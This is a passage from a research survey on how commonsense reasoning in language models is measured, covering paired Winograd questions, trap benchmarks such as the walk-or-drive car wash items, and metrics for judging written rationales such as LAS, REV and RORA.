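| Guesses on every sentence | 100 | 25 |
| Understands 80 pairs, guesses on the rest | 180 | 85 |
| Understands 80 pairs, picks the first-named candidate in the rest | 180 | 80 |
| Has a 90% chance of being right on each sentence | 180 | 81 |

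The group score can distinguish a fixed preference from guessing, which single answers can't. The group score is less informative about good models. Three of these models get 90% of single sentences right, and their group scores differ by only a few points.

Elazar and colleagues tested a version of RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande. It got 89.7% of Winograd sentences right, but got both sentences right in only 79.4% of pairs. Most of that drop would be expected if the model's errors were independent, since it would then get both sentences right in about 80.5% of pairs.

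RoBERTa got both twins right in 108 of the 136 pairs and gave 244 right answers in total, which leaves one right answer for each of the other 28 pairs. In those pairs, it chose the same candidate for both twins. A model that falls back on a fixed preference would do this, but a model with scattered errors might too, because it would get both twins wrong in only one or two pairs.

On the WinoGrande sentences that have twins, the same model got 71.5% of individual sentences right and got both twins right in 58.5% of pairs, which implies that it got both wrong in about 15% of pairs. In those pairs it changed its answer between twins, but in the wrong direction, so a fixed preference for one answer can't explain these errors.

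### Word association and switched names

In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) looked for Winograd sentences that a model could solve by word association. Human annotators identified 37 of the 273, or 13.5%. One of these describes "it" as very famous, where "it" could refer to a map or a building. People describe buildings as famous far more often than they do maps.

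The researchers then tested the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and compared the probabilities GPT-2 assigned to the words that followed. It got 91.9% of the associative sentences right, compared with 65.7% of the others.

This is good evidence that associations helped GPT-2, but they account for only part of its score. It gave 189 right answers, about 52 more than expected from guessing, and roughly 30% of that gain (about 15 answers) came from the associative sentences. The rest came from sentences in which the annotators saw no clear association, though they may have missed subtler ones.

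Trichelair and colleagues also swapped the two candidates within a sentence. In one example, Emma doesn't pass the ball to Janie although "she" saw that her teammate was open. "She" refers to Emma in the original and to Janie after the swap. A model biased toward one of the names will give the same answer both times. The *consistency score* is the share of answers that change, as they should, across the 131 sentences that still make sense after the swap.

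GPT-2's accuracy on these sentences fell from 67.9% to 61.8%, and its consistency score was 63.4%. These figures imply that it got both versions right in 61 cases, or 47%. The accuracy of a combination of 14 other language models fell from 63.4% to 53.4%, close to guessing, and the combination changed only 44% of its answers.

A model can get a perfect consistency score without understanding the question. One that always picks the first-named person would choose Emma and then, after the names are switched, Janie, so its answer would change every time, as the score requires. This preference for a position shows up in the twins with a changed word but not in switching, which detects only preferences for particular names.

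Ruan, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining and Sentence Structure Modelling for Winograd Schema Challenge*, used a stricter measure that counts a pair as correct only if the model answers both versions correctly. They trained BERT on 1,882 similar sentences and gave it information about grammatical structure. It correctly answered 74.1% of the original sentences, 72.5% of those with the names switched and 66.4% of the pairs, so its answers depended much less on the names. But training without the grammatical information raised the larger BERT's accuracy by 27 points on the associative sentences and by only about 15 on the others. BERT may therefore have improved partly through better word association.

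SWAG, the predecessor of HellaSwag, has no paired questions, so Trichelair and colleagues tested it by removing the context. BERT chose the right ending 70.0% of the time from the four endings alone and 80.9% with the context, compared with 25% for guessing. In one question, a wrong ending has a piñata bounce "bigger than a third", which a model can reject without the context. BERT could get about four fifths of its advantage over guessing from the endings alone, although it may still have used the context when it had it.

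### Sentences with the important parts missing

To look for cues that human annotators might miss, Elazar and colleagues deleted parts of the Winograd sentences. One version removed both candidate answers, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". Another kept only the clause with the pronoun, "because it is too large". RoBERTa still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase.

| Input | Winograd, single | Winograd, pairs | WinoGrande, single | WinoGrande, pairs |
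|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| Candidates removed | 60.7% | 40.4% | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% | 53.1% | 22.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Elazar and colleagues consider these fragments nonsensical and attribute any score above chance to artifacts. That seems right for the pronoun fragments, because RoBERTa's pair score on them was exactly 25% when the researchers left out the associative sentences.

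The version without candidates is harder to interpret. If a person reads that something "doesn't fit into" something else and must choose between a trophy and a suitcase, they can probably work out which goes inside the other. RoBERTa's 40.4% may therefore partly reflect knowledge about objects. It may also partly reflect memorised sentences, since the trophy example is common on the web.

Elazar and colleagues then tested models that had not been trained on Winograd-style questions. They replaced the pronoun with the correct candidate and left a blank for the word that differs between the twin questions. The model had to choose "large" or "small" to complete "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too ___", and then to complete the same sentence ending in "because the suitcase is too ___".

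On WinoGrande, all six models got fewer than 25% of pairs right, and the best got 20.8%. Elazar and colleagues describe this as random performance and conclude that the models had learned most of their apparent common sense from WinoGrande's training questions. But on the original Winograd sentences, the best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, got 57.6% of pairs right, and 54.8% when associative pairs were excluded. Elazar and colleagues give these results less weight because the Winograd set contains more artifacts.

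"Random" is also a misleading description of the WinoGrande results. A model that gets exactly one twin right has filled both blanks with the same word, and the share of pairs in which this happens is

$$2\times(\text{single accuracy}-\text{group score})$$

The smaller ALBERT model answered exactly one question correctly in about 90% of pairs, calculated from its accuracy on single questions and on whole pairs as 2 × (52.8% − 7.6%). The figure for ALBERT-xxlarge is 76%, while guessing would give 50%. The models usually preferred the same word whichever candidate the sentence named.

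### After the Winograd challenge fell

At the only official Winograd competition, in 2016, the best system got 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun questions. By November 2019, a system trained on WinoGrande got 90.1% on the Winograd sentences. Models without such training also did well. Han, Fang and colleagues (2024) report in *Concept-Reversed Winograd Schema Challenge* that GPT-4 got 85.9% of single sentences and 80.9% of pairs right with no examples in the prompt, and 91.9% and 86.0% with one example.

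Memorisation may have contributed to correct answers. Scoring questions in pairs doesn't prevent this, because a model can memorise both questions in a pair. *WinoWhat* reports that RedPajama, a large collection of text for training models, contains 58.2% of the Winograd sentences.

Han and colleagues made new sentences by replacing the people a pronoun could refer to with ones that suggest the wrong answer. In the original, a man can't lift his son because "he" was so weak. In the new version, a bodybuilder can't lift a frail senior because "he" was so weak. "He" still refers to the person who can't do the lifting, but "weak" is now more closely associated with the senior. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 53.9% on single sentences and 37.3% on pairs.

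The drop shows that GPT-4 was sensitive to these associations. But Han and colleagues chose candidates that had fooled another model, and a bodybuilder too weak to lift a frail person is odd enough to make a human reader hesitate. Adding one example to the prompt raised GPT-4's scores to 76.5% and 68.6%, so it could often make the inference. The test used a 2024 version of GPT-4, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

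In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan and colleagues argue that beating the test didn't establish what its creators had hoped, because the questions didn't adequately test common sense. The creators did achieve their other two aims, which were that people would find the questions easy and that the answers would be simple to mark. According to the paper, the mistake was to assume that because people use common sense to resolve pronouns, programs must too.

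Kocijan and colleagues use the trophy example to illustrate the gap between passing the test and having common sense. Someone who understands why the trophy doesn't fit can use the same knowledge to pack a box or program a robot to load one. A model might learn enough about language to resolve the pronoun without being able to do either. They doubt that any large set of small, similar questions can establish whether a model has common sense, and suggest longer tasks or interactive questioning instead. They based their low opinion of language models' common sense on systems from 2022 and earlier, but the gap doesn't depend on how good the models are.

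### BrainBench and other trap questions

More recent tests often use questions in which an obvious cue suggests a wrong answer. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 such questions, five in each of 20 categories. One is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to get there. Another is whether someone whose internet is down should google the problem or call the provider.

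Tang tested eight models, including these six:

| Model | Accuracy | Questions right in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27.0% |

Tang calls the last column *consistency*, which here means answering the same question correctly every time. It measures reliability but can't detect a stable shortcut. For example, a model that always recommends driving would get the rental car question right in every run.

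Tang describes ten runs per question but gives totals out of 300, which implies three runs. Each category score would then rest on 15 answers per model, so one answer changes it by 6.7 points. Extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the category with the rental car by 6.7 points, or one answer, and raised GPT-5.4's by 13.3 points, or two answers.

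That category and one about what an observer can see were the hardest, with an average accuracy of 40%. All eight models failed the same three of the 100 questions in every run. Tang didn't test people formally, so some of the failures could reflect unclear questions.

### Trap questions with twins

BrainBench's questions aren't paired, so a model can do well on some of them through a bias towards the less obvious option. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this in *The Model Says Walk* with CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday choices, each in two versions that differ by a few words. An unstated constraint applies in only one of the versions. For example, the item to be moved may be a couch, which is too heavy for a person to carry, or a lamp, which isn't.

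They measure *selectivity*:

$$S=p_A-p_R$$

Here *p<sub>A</sub>* is how often a model chooses the option that respects the constraint when it applies, and *p<sub>R</sub>* is how often it chooses the same option after the constraint is removed. A perfect model has a selectivity of 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always recommends driving gets every trap question right but has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0.

| | Respects the constraint when it applies | Acts as if it applied when it doesn't | Selectivity |
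|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models in the study applied constraints that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the trap questions alone but fourth in selectivity. The human scores are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select the questions.

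When a model correctly answers a question with a misleading cue but gets the paired question wrong, it may have a general bias towards the cautious option, or it may have detected the constraint and then applied it too widely. Li and colleagues therefore make no claim about what happens inside the models.

Models still missed some constraints that did apply, especially when an object had to be at the destination. They chose correctly on 73% of those questions, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of constraints. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues tested these models in July 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

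### Whether the cue also affects the right answers

If a model says to walk to the car wash, the short distance has probably misled it on that question. This doesn't show that distance produced its correct answers to other questions. Li and colleagues examined this more directly by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They measured each model's preference for walking over driving as a difference in log-probability:

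$$s=\log P(\text{walk})-\log P(\text{drive})$$

A positive score favours walking. They compared trips to a car wash with trips to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model based its answer on the need to bring the car, its car wash score should stay below zero at every distance. Instead, the score fell with distance much as the coffee shop score did, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. The car wash scores were lower by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model.

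Six of the seven models recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving at some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Distance was therefore part of the reason they correctly recommended driving to a distant car wash. The need for the car also contributed, since it lowered the score for walking at every distance.

The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving to the car wash at every distance, but its score followed the same pattern. It only weakly preferred walking for coffee 10 metres away, with a score of 0.9. The car wash lowered its scores by about 2.5 on average, which would bring that score to roughly −1.6 and favour driving. A model that started at 5 would still recommend walking after the same reduction. If the only question had been the one about 100 metres, GPT-OSS-120B would have looked like the one model that understood the problem.

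A model can also have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests for impossible tasks, such as using a lighter 50 metres underwater, and added numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the problem and declined to go ahead in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. These rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept rewriting the requests and selected versions that a strong model got wrong.

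Wu and colleagues then returned to answers in which four models had noticed the problem but helped anyway. When the researchers asked about the relevant fact without the original task, the models gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time. The researchers conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models have. This conclusion is convincing for these answers but unsurprising, since the models had already noticed the problem. It doesn't explain the cases in which a model never mentioned the problem, which made up 31.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers.

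Prompts that draw attention to the goal can greatly affect a model's accuracy on a single trap question. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times, and it never recommended driving. When the prompt made it set out the situation and the task first, it recommended driving 85% of the time. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials with the same kind of prompt, and every answer mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. When that prompt was part of a longer one, of the kind companies use in products, the model answered correctly in at most 30% of trials.

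Such gains may not carry over to paired questions. Li and colleagues tried three general prompts on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations significantly improved selectivity, by 0.04. When they asked GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering, its accuracy on the trap questions was almost unchanged, but it applied absent constraints 5 percentage points more often. A fourth prompt asked models to imagine that the most prominent object or place was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 did as well on the trap questions as before, but its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53 because it began applying constraints where there were none.

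## Asking for the reason behind the answer

Paired questions show whether a model's choices change when the facts of a situation change, but researchers still have to infer the model's reasons from those choices. They can also ask about reasons directly, by having the model sort good reasons from bad ones or write its own.

### Recognising a good reason

For *WinoWhy*, Zhang, Zhao and Song (2020) asked five crowd workers to explain the answer to each of 273 Winograd questions. In two of the questions, a fish ate a worm, and the task is to decide which of them "it" refers to. When "it" was hungry, the answer is the fish, and one worker explained that hungry creatures tend to eat. The answer changes to the worm when "it" was tasty, and a worker wrote that the worm is the one being eaten.

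The researchers used the reasons for each question as candidate wrong reasons for its twin. The remark about the worm is true and concerns the same meal, but raters rejected it as a reason why the fish was hungry. GPT-2 generated another five candidates per question. Five people then judged each of the 4,095 candidates. A reason counted as good if at least four of them accepted it and as bad if at most one did. This left 1,270 good reasons and 1,595 bad ones. Some reasons taken from a twin question were good, such as "Only small objects can fit into large objects", which explains both of the trophy sentences.

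To test a model, Zhang and colleagues joined each question and reason into one text and had the model compute the text's probability. If the probability was above a cutoff, they counted the model as accepting the reason. For each model, they chose the cutoff that gave it the best score.

| Model | Winograd questions | WinoWhy reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large trained on WinoGrande | 87.6% | 58.2% |
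| GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 69.2% | 55.8% |
| RoBERTa-large without that training | 52.8% | 55.7% |
| Calling every reason bad | n/a | 55.7% |

The best model answered nearly 88% of the questions correctly, but when judging reasons it scored only 2.5 points higher than a rule that calls every reason bad. The paper suggests that models can answer Winograd questions without fully understanding the reasons. However, the scoring method probably accounts for some of the gap. It used one probability cutoff for every question, although long or unusual text has a low probability whether or not it makes sense. It would have been fairer to compare the good reason with the borrowed one for the same question, since a model might still have given the good one a higher probability.

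Training on WinoWhy raised the best accuracy to 77.8%. Some of that improvement could come from style, because GPT-2 wrote a third of the candidate reasons and some of those contained gibberish.

A related test is whether a piece of knowledge is enough to settle the answer. In *CIKQA*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2023) collected 14,599 two-option questions from four sources, including COPA and CommonsenseQA, and automatically retrieved a few facts for each from knowledge graphs. Five people marked whether the facts were accurate and sufficient. By a strict standard of four votes out of five, only 20.6% of the questions had sufficient facts, including about 10% of those from CommonsenseQA and 27% of those from COPA. These results fit the poor ratings that people gave graph paths in other experiments.

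The researchers then trained BERT-base, a small model by current standards, to make the same judgement. It reached 65% on a balanced set, where guessing would give 50%. Yet when the model answered the questions themselves, adding the facts raised accuracy by 15.3 points on questions with sufficient facts, compared with 4.2 points across all questions. The model could therefore benefit from good knowledge that it couldn't reliably recognise. It may also have benefited in a shallow way, by picking whichever option the facts mentioned.

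### Writing a reason

The best-known collection of written reasons for commonsense answers is CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations). Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, showed crowd workers CommonsenseQA questions with the right answer marked and asked why it was the most appropriate answer. Workers highlighted the relevant words in the question and then wrote a rationale of at least four words. For a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, one worker wrote that this usually indicates a good time.

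The researchers trained a language model on these rationales and had it write new ones, which they gave to BERT along with the questions. BERT's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 72.6% on a version of CommonsenseQA with three options per question. This was an early sign that written reasoning can help a model answer questions, as chain-of-thought reasoning does now.

Only one worker wrote each CoS-E rationale, and many are poor. In 2021, Aggarwal and colleagues published ECQA, a more careful set whose rationales explain why the right option is right and why each of the others is wrong.

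*CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) has no answer options. It contains 15,000 "why" questions about real people, places and events. One question is why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. Acceptable answers are that An is not a South Korean citizen, that An was born in 2003 and Choi took office in 1979, and that the public didn't elect Choi.

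The researchers wrote the questions from general rules, such as one about when a traveller needs no visa. GPT-5.1 proposed more rules, and two people had to approve each one. The researchers then filled in the rules with facts from Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. Two people looked for further causes in the same facts, and the set includes those that both found.

GPT-4o marked an answer correct if it was logically equivalent to at least one of the listed causes. The researchers also used BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts, to measure how closely each answer resembled the listed causes.

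| Model | Correct, obscure subjects | Correct, well-known subjects | BERTScore, obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.9% | 68.5% | 0.289 |
| GPT-5.1 | 57.1% | 60.5% | 0.242 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 46.2% | 0.375 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.9% | 41.6% | 0.207 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 39.2% | 43.4% | 0.323 |

Gemini's answers resembled the listed ones most closely but were correct much less often than o3's, so how closely an explanation resembles a listed one is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

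The low scores may understate what the models can do. A model loses the point if it gives a valid cause that isn't on the list, and Toroghi and colleagues don't report checking GPT-4o's verdicts against human judgments. A model may also fail because it lacks a fact, such as somebody's citizenship, even though it has learned the rule about visas. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since come out.

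*Right for Right Reasons* (Toroghi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) separated factual errors from errors of inference in an earlier experiment with yes-or-no questions. When obscure subjects replaced well-known ones, the accuracy of a model using chain of thought fell from 70% to 32%. Human ratings of its reasoning quality hardly changed, at 0.90 and 0.89 out of 1, while ratings of its factual accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.54. Most of the extra wrong answers therefore seem to come from missing or false facts.

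### Rationales that restate the answer

A rationale can point to the right answer without explaining it. Suppose two models both answer that Lena changed her clothes because the rain had soaked them, and each gives a reason:

- *Circular:* "The downpour had drenched what she was wearing."
- *Causal:* "She had no umbrella, and wet cloth is cold and unpleasant to sit in."

The circular rationale replaces "rain" with "downpour" and "soaked" with "drenched". Anyone who read it alongside the three options would pick the right one, but would not learn why wet clothes make a person change. This is the same synonym shortcut, except that the match is now between the rationale and the answer.

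When a rationale gives away the answer, researchers call it *label leakage*. This inflates any measure based only on whether a rationale helps a reader find the answer. When Rajani and colleagues gave BERT the human rationales at test time, its accuracy rose to 89.8%. With the rationale and options but no question, it still reached 84.5%. The workers who wrote the rationales had already seen the right answer, and 58% of the rationales contain it word for word.

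*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) sorts the 1,221 rationales in the development set of the five-option version of CoS-E by whether they give away the answer and whether they add background knowledge.

| | Adds background knowledge | Adds none |
|---|---|---|
| Gives away the answer | 6.7% | 44.8% |
| Doesn't give it away | 4.8% | 43.7% |

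To explain why someone would find a cheap book in a discount store, one worker wrote "discount shop retail shop". Asked why a person would like a large house, another wrote "This word is most relevant", which neither explains nor reveals the answer.

However, a rationale that leaks the answer can still be good. In a comparison of 120 questions, raters found that 86% of ECQA's rationales added background knowledge, compared with 30% of CoS-E's. ECQA's rationales also gave away the answer more often (83% versus 43%). A good explanation usually mentions what it explains. Even the causal rationale about Lena includes the word "wet", which is both part of the reason and a strong clue. A useful measure therefore has to capture what a rationale adds beyond the clue.

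### Measuring what a rationale adds

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, start from the idea that an explanation should help an observer predict what a model will answer. Their observer, called a simulator, is a second language model. For each question *i*, the gain from the explanation is

$$d_i=\text{hit}_i(\text{question and explanation})-\text{hit}_i(\text{question alone})$$

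Each term is 1 if the simulator predicts the model's answer from the information in brackets and 0 if it doesn't. If the simulator guesses "party" from Lena's question alone but guesses the model's answer, "rain", when it also sees either rationale, both rationales get 1 − 0 = 1.

To correct for leakage, the researchers divide the questions into two groups. In the leaking group, the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. In the other group, it can't. The final score, LAS, is the average of the two groups' mean gains:

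$$\text{LAS}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{non-leaking}}d_i+\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{leaking}}d_i\right)$$

The groups count equally whatever their sizes, *n*<sub>0</sub> and *n*<sub>1</sub>. In this invented example, one system mostly writes circular rationales and another mostly writes causal ones, for the same 100 answers:

| | Mostly circular | Mostly causal |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking: correct predictions without and with the rationale | 60 and 90, out of 90 | 43 and 55, out of 60 |
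| Non-leaking: correct predictions without and with the rationale | 5 and 4, out of 10 | 22 and 32, out of 40 |
| Overall gain | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| LAS | (0.33 − 0.10)/2 = 0.12 | (0.20 + 0.25)/2 = 0.23 |

The circular rationales help the simulator more overall, but the causal ones have a higher LAS because they also help when they don't reveal the answer.

Hase and colleagues found a similar contrast on CoS-E. The simulator predicted 90.1% of answers correctly with human rationales and 92.3% with rationales from a model trained to answer and explain together. Yet LAS was 14.7 percentage points for the human rationales and −1.3 for the model's. The score for a single question still can't distinguish the two rationales about Lena, and LAS is undefined if every rationale leaks.

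REV, by Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compares each rationale with an empty one. The empty rationale, *b*, turns the question and answer into one sentence, such as "Lena changed her clothes because the rain had soaked them." The researchers train one evaluator to produce the answer *y* from this sentence and another to produce it from the sentence plus the real rationale *r*:

$$\text{REV}=\log P(y|r,b)-\log P(y|b)$$

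Suppose the evaluator assigns the right answer a probability of 0.60 when given the empty sentence. If the circular rationale raises this to 0.63, it scores log(0.63/0.60), or about 0.05. If the causal rationale raises it to 0.90, it scores about 0.41.

Human rationales from ECQA averaged a REV score of 0.79 and those from CoS-E 0.24, in line with their known quality. But REV can fail on individual cases. For the answer "get tired", one model wrote that if you do housework all day, "it's likely to happen if you are getting tired". This circular rationale scored 1.36, well above both human averages.

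This may be because the empty sentence already contains the answer. The evaluator doesn't receive the question separately, so it has to identify which words in the sentence are the answer. A rationale can help with that without explaining anything. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that simply restating the question produced a REV score of 0.436.

RORA instead gives its evaluator the question and trains it to ignore words that leak the answer:

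1. *Find the leaking words.* A small model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. The researchers use a small one because it is likely to rely on shortcuts, and then calculate which words influenced it most.
2. *Rewrite them.* Another model fills in those places as if each possible answer were correct. The right answer stays the same in every copy, so the rewritten words no longer reliably indicate it.
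3. *Train the evaluator on all the copies.* A penalty discourages it from using features that work in some copies but not in others.

The score is the average of

$$\log P_{\Phi}(y|x,r)-\log P_{\Theta}(y|x)$$

Here *x* is the question, Φ is the trained evaluator, and Θ is a baseline model that sees only the question. If the baseline gives the answer about the rain a probability of 0.40, a circular rationale that raises the probability to 0.44 scores about 0.10, while a causal rationale that raises it to 0.80 scores about 0.69.

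Jiang and colleagues compared the measures on CommonsenseQA questions. The scales differ, so only the order within each column matters.

| Rationale | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.365 | 0.284 | 1.30 |
| CoS-E | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.398 |
| Question and answer combined in a sentence | 0.425 | 0.013 | 0.325 |
| "The answer is ..." | 0.506 | −0.010 | 0.025 |

LAS ranked the emptiest rationale highest. REV and RORA both ranked the ECQA rationales first, but REV did badly on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. There, REV scored a bare statement of the answer (0.147) above the human rationales (−0.038), while RORA scored the human rationales higher (0.115 versus 0.038).

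RORA doesn't remove all the leakage. A score of 0.325 means that combining the question and answer in a sentence still made the right answer about 1.4 times as likely. The result also depends on how aggressively the method looks for leaking words. The circular rationales in this comparison repeat the answer's words, so the comparison doesn't show how well RORA would detect a circular rationale that uses "drenched" for "soaked". None of the three measures checks whether a rationale is true.

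### Explaining every option

A model can often produce an explanation for whichever answer it chose. In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) therefore had models explain both alternatives in each COPA question and compared the explanations. Their method, IBE-Eval, is named after inference to the best explanation, a philosophical account in which people choose the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence.

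In the COPA question about the broken toe, the model explains how a dropped hammer could have broken it and how a hole in a sock could have. It writes each explanation as a series of if-then steps and lists its assumptions. IBE-Eval then measures several features:

- *Consistency* is whether the steps logically lead from the cause to the effect. GPT-3.5 translates them into a programming language for logic, and a solver looks for a proof.
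- *Parsimony* has two measures. Proof depth is the number of rules in the proof, and concept drift is the number of nouns in the explanation that appear in neither the cause nor the effect.
- *Coherence* is how strongly the "if" part of each step implies the "then" part, according to a model trained on natural language inference.
- *Uncertainty* is how much the text hedges, with words like "might" and "probably".

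A regression model fitted on a small set of examples combines each explanation's features into one score, and the alternative whose explanation scores higher becomes the answer. The hole in the sock should score lower because it needs a longer explanation, perhaps one in which the toe catches on furniture.

The researchers tested explanations from three models on COPA and on 500 questions from E-CARE, a larger dataset of the same kind. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

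| Basis for choosing | COPA, GPT-3.5 | COPA, Llama 2 13B | COPA, Llama 2 7B | E-CARE, GPT-3.5 | E-CARE, Llama 2 13B | E-CARE, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 51% | 52% | 55% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Proof depth | 67% | 53% | 63% | 66% | 56% | 54% |
| Concept drift | 67% | 63% | 58% | 66% | 57% | 57% |
| Coherence | 66% | 66% | 56% | 56% | 57% | 59% |
| Uncertainty | 70% | 65% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
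| All features | 77% | 74% | 70% | 74% | 70% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 59% | 47% | 63% | 43% | 61% | 52% |
| People | 95% | 100% | 91% | 90% | 91% | 92% |

Consistency barely helped predict whether an answer was correct, because the models also wrote logically valid explanations for wrong answers. Hedging was the strongest predictor in the regression analysis, and it was more common in explanations of wrong answers. This suggests the models could to some extent identify the less likely alternative, but it doesn't show whether they used causal knowledge or word associations.

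People's high scores don't necessarily show that they judge explanations well, because they may already know the answer. Someone who knows that hammers break toes will choose the hammer over the sock, however convincing the model's explanation for the sock is.

A circular explanation, which only restates the cause and effect, also gets the best possible parsimony scores because it needs a single step and introduces no new nouns. Dalal and colleagues checked for this and found that only about 2% of explanations had a concept drift of zero. But their definition counts "downpour" as a new noun when the question has "rain", so their check could miss circular explanations that use synonyms.

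### What people see in a rationale

Researchers usually check automatic measures against human ratings, but the ratings depend heavily on the instructions. In the studies of REV and RORA, crowd workers first judged whether a rationale justified the answer. If it did, they rated how much information it added beyond the question and answer, from none to enough. They were instructed to ignore mistakes in the rationale and to accept that the answer might be wrong, so a high rating doesn't mean the rationale is true.

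How much raters agree also depends on what they are judging. The last four rows of this table come from Sun and colleagues' experiments with crowd workers.

| Question for raters | Agreement (kappa, at most 1) |
|---|---|
| Is this reason plausible? (WinoWhy) | 0.88 |
| Are these facts accurate and sufficient? (CIKQA) | 0.83 |
| Which option does this rationale point to? | 0.73 |
| Which of two rationales would you use to explain the answer? | 0.61 |
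| Which of two rationales adds background knowledge? | 0.43 |
| Does this rationale give away the answer? | 0.26 for ECQA, 0.30 for CoS-E |

WinoWhy's high figure is probably due in part to GPT-2's worst suggestions, which are easy to reject. Crowd workers agreed poorly when Sun and colleagues asked them directly about leakage, but much better when they had to guess the answer from the rationale. When three of the researchers judged leakage in CoS-E themselves, their agreement reached 0.84, so the concept is not too vague to use, but untrained raters may find it hard to apply.

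Leakage can also make a rationale look better to human raters. Hase and colleagues had crowd workers rate explanations of CommonsenseQA answers on a five-point scale. Explanations that gave away the answer averaged 2.58, and the others averaged 2.44. The difference is small, but leakage predicted the ratings better than anything else they measured, and LAS scores didn't predict the ratings at all.

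A likely reason is that raters already know the answer and much of the background. Someone who reads that the downpour drenched Lena's clothes can infer that wet clothes are uncomfortable without noticing that the rationale never mentions it. The sentence is fluent, relevant and true, so it feels like an explanation. In 9% of cases in Sun and colleagues' comparison, raters preferred a sentence that merely restated the question and answers over the ECQA rationale.

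Fluent text can support a wrong answer just as well. Chen and colleagues altered a model's input until its answer to the housework question changed from "get tired" to "backache". The model then wrote that "Backache is a condition of being tired", and this rationale had a REV score of 1.29, nearly as high as the rationale for the right answer. They also scored the chains of thought of two larger models, GPT-3 and LaMDA. GPT-3 answered 77% of questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA had the slightly higher average REV score, 0.99 compared with 0.92.

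Asking people to use a rationale may be more informative than asking whether they like it. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people answer questions with the help of model-written rationales, and found that the rationales helped much less than they should. Concise rationales that added something new tended to help more. A model's accuracy was a poor guide to whether its rationales would help people.

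### What a good rationale proves

A model that writes the causal rationale about Lena can state why someone in wet clothes would change them. That is stronger evidence of ability than choosing option (a), but the model may still have chosen (a) by matching words.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that a model can write good rationales without working out the answers. They gave a model the correct answers to ECQA questions and had it write the reasons. Its rationales had an average REV score of 0.78, almost the same as the 0.79 for human ones. When the model had to write a rationale before answering, the score was 0.56. The better rationales can't have produced the answers, because the model already had the answers when it wrote the rationales.

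A poor rationale is weak evidence too. The crowd worker who wrote "discount shop retail shop" surely knew why people look for cheap books in discount stores. To find out whether a rationale influenced an answer, researchers need a different kind of experiment, such as changing the rationale and seeing whether the answer changes.

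## Whether the model uses the reasoning it gives

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so researchers can test whether a model uses it by changing the chain and checking whether the model still chooses the same option. The experiments that damaged a system's knowledge graph worked similarly, but here researchers damage text that the model wrote itself.

### Four ways to disturb a chain of thought

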